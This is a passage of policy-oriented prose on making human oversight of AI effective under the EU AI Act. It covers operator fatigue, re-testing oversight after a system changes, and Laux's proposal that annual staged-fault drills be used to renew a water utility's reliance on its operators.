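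Regulators could judge whether oversight is "effective" by Sterz and colleagues' four requirements: power, knowledge, self-control and the intention to reduce risk. Articles 14 and 26 clearly cover power and knowledge. They deal less fully with self-control and intention, which can fail when an operator is exhausted after nine hours of watching a quiet screen or fears punishment for an unnecessary stop. Those problems depend on shifts and management, so a provider can't fix them with a better display.

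A regulator would also have to ask these questions more than once for systems that learn. An operator who knows the January version of the controller well may misread the June version. The EU could require a new test of oversight after a certain amount of change, even if the changes were planned. The FDA's plans are a possible model, because a manufacturer's tests for each major update could include how well doctors perform with the device.

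Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and suggests designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or biased. Democracies already treat officials this way by requiring them to give reasons, limiting their terms, dividing decisions among several people and letting courts review the results. For the water network, a limited term could mean that the utility's permission to rely on its three operators expires every year. To renew it, the operators would have to stop a staged fault in the current version of the controller before it burst a pipe.
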